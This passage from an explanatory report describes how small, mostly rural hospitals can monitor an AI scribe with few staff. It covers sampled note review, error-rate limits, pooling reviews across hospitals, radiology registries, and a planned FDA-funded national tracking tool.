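A small hospital may use an AI scribe but have no audit department, no equity lead and only one IT manager. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were less likely than others to adopt predictive AI, after allowing for other characteristics, but found no significant difference for generative AI. Chang and colleagues found that smaller hospitals also less often used local data to check their predictive tools for accuracy and bias.

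Such a hospital should own fewer signals properly instead of copying the whole table. Suppose its AI scribe drafts 500 notes a month. A quality nurse could read the incident reports each day and review 50 random notes a month, which takes about eight hours. The IT manager could watch for updates and failures, with the nurse as deputy. A senior doctor would have the authority to switch the scribe off. At an error rate of 2%, 50 notes contain about one error, which is too few to track the rate from month to month. The nurse can still look for dangerous errors and estimate the rate once a year.

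Sharing the work helps more. Six small hospitals with the same scribe and the same review standard would have 300 reviewed notes a month between them, as many as the illustrative hospital. One of them would need to name an owner for the combined chart. Registries can pool results on a larger scale. Joyce and colleagues describe a registry, run by the American College of Radiology, that automatically collects results from certain imaging tools and reports back to each hospital.

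A national source of comparisons is also planned in the United States. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to track AI-enabled devices in hospitals and test some of them in its laboratory. It will form an advisory group of hospitals, analyse 12 months of data from their devices and publish the results in a free online tool. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so a full year of data is unlikely before 2028. The contract covers medical devices, which may exclude many AI scribes. Once the tool is ready, a small hospital will still need someone responsible for checking it.
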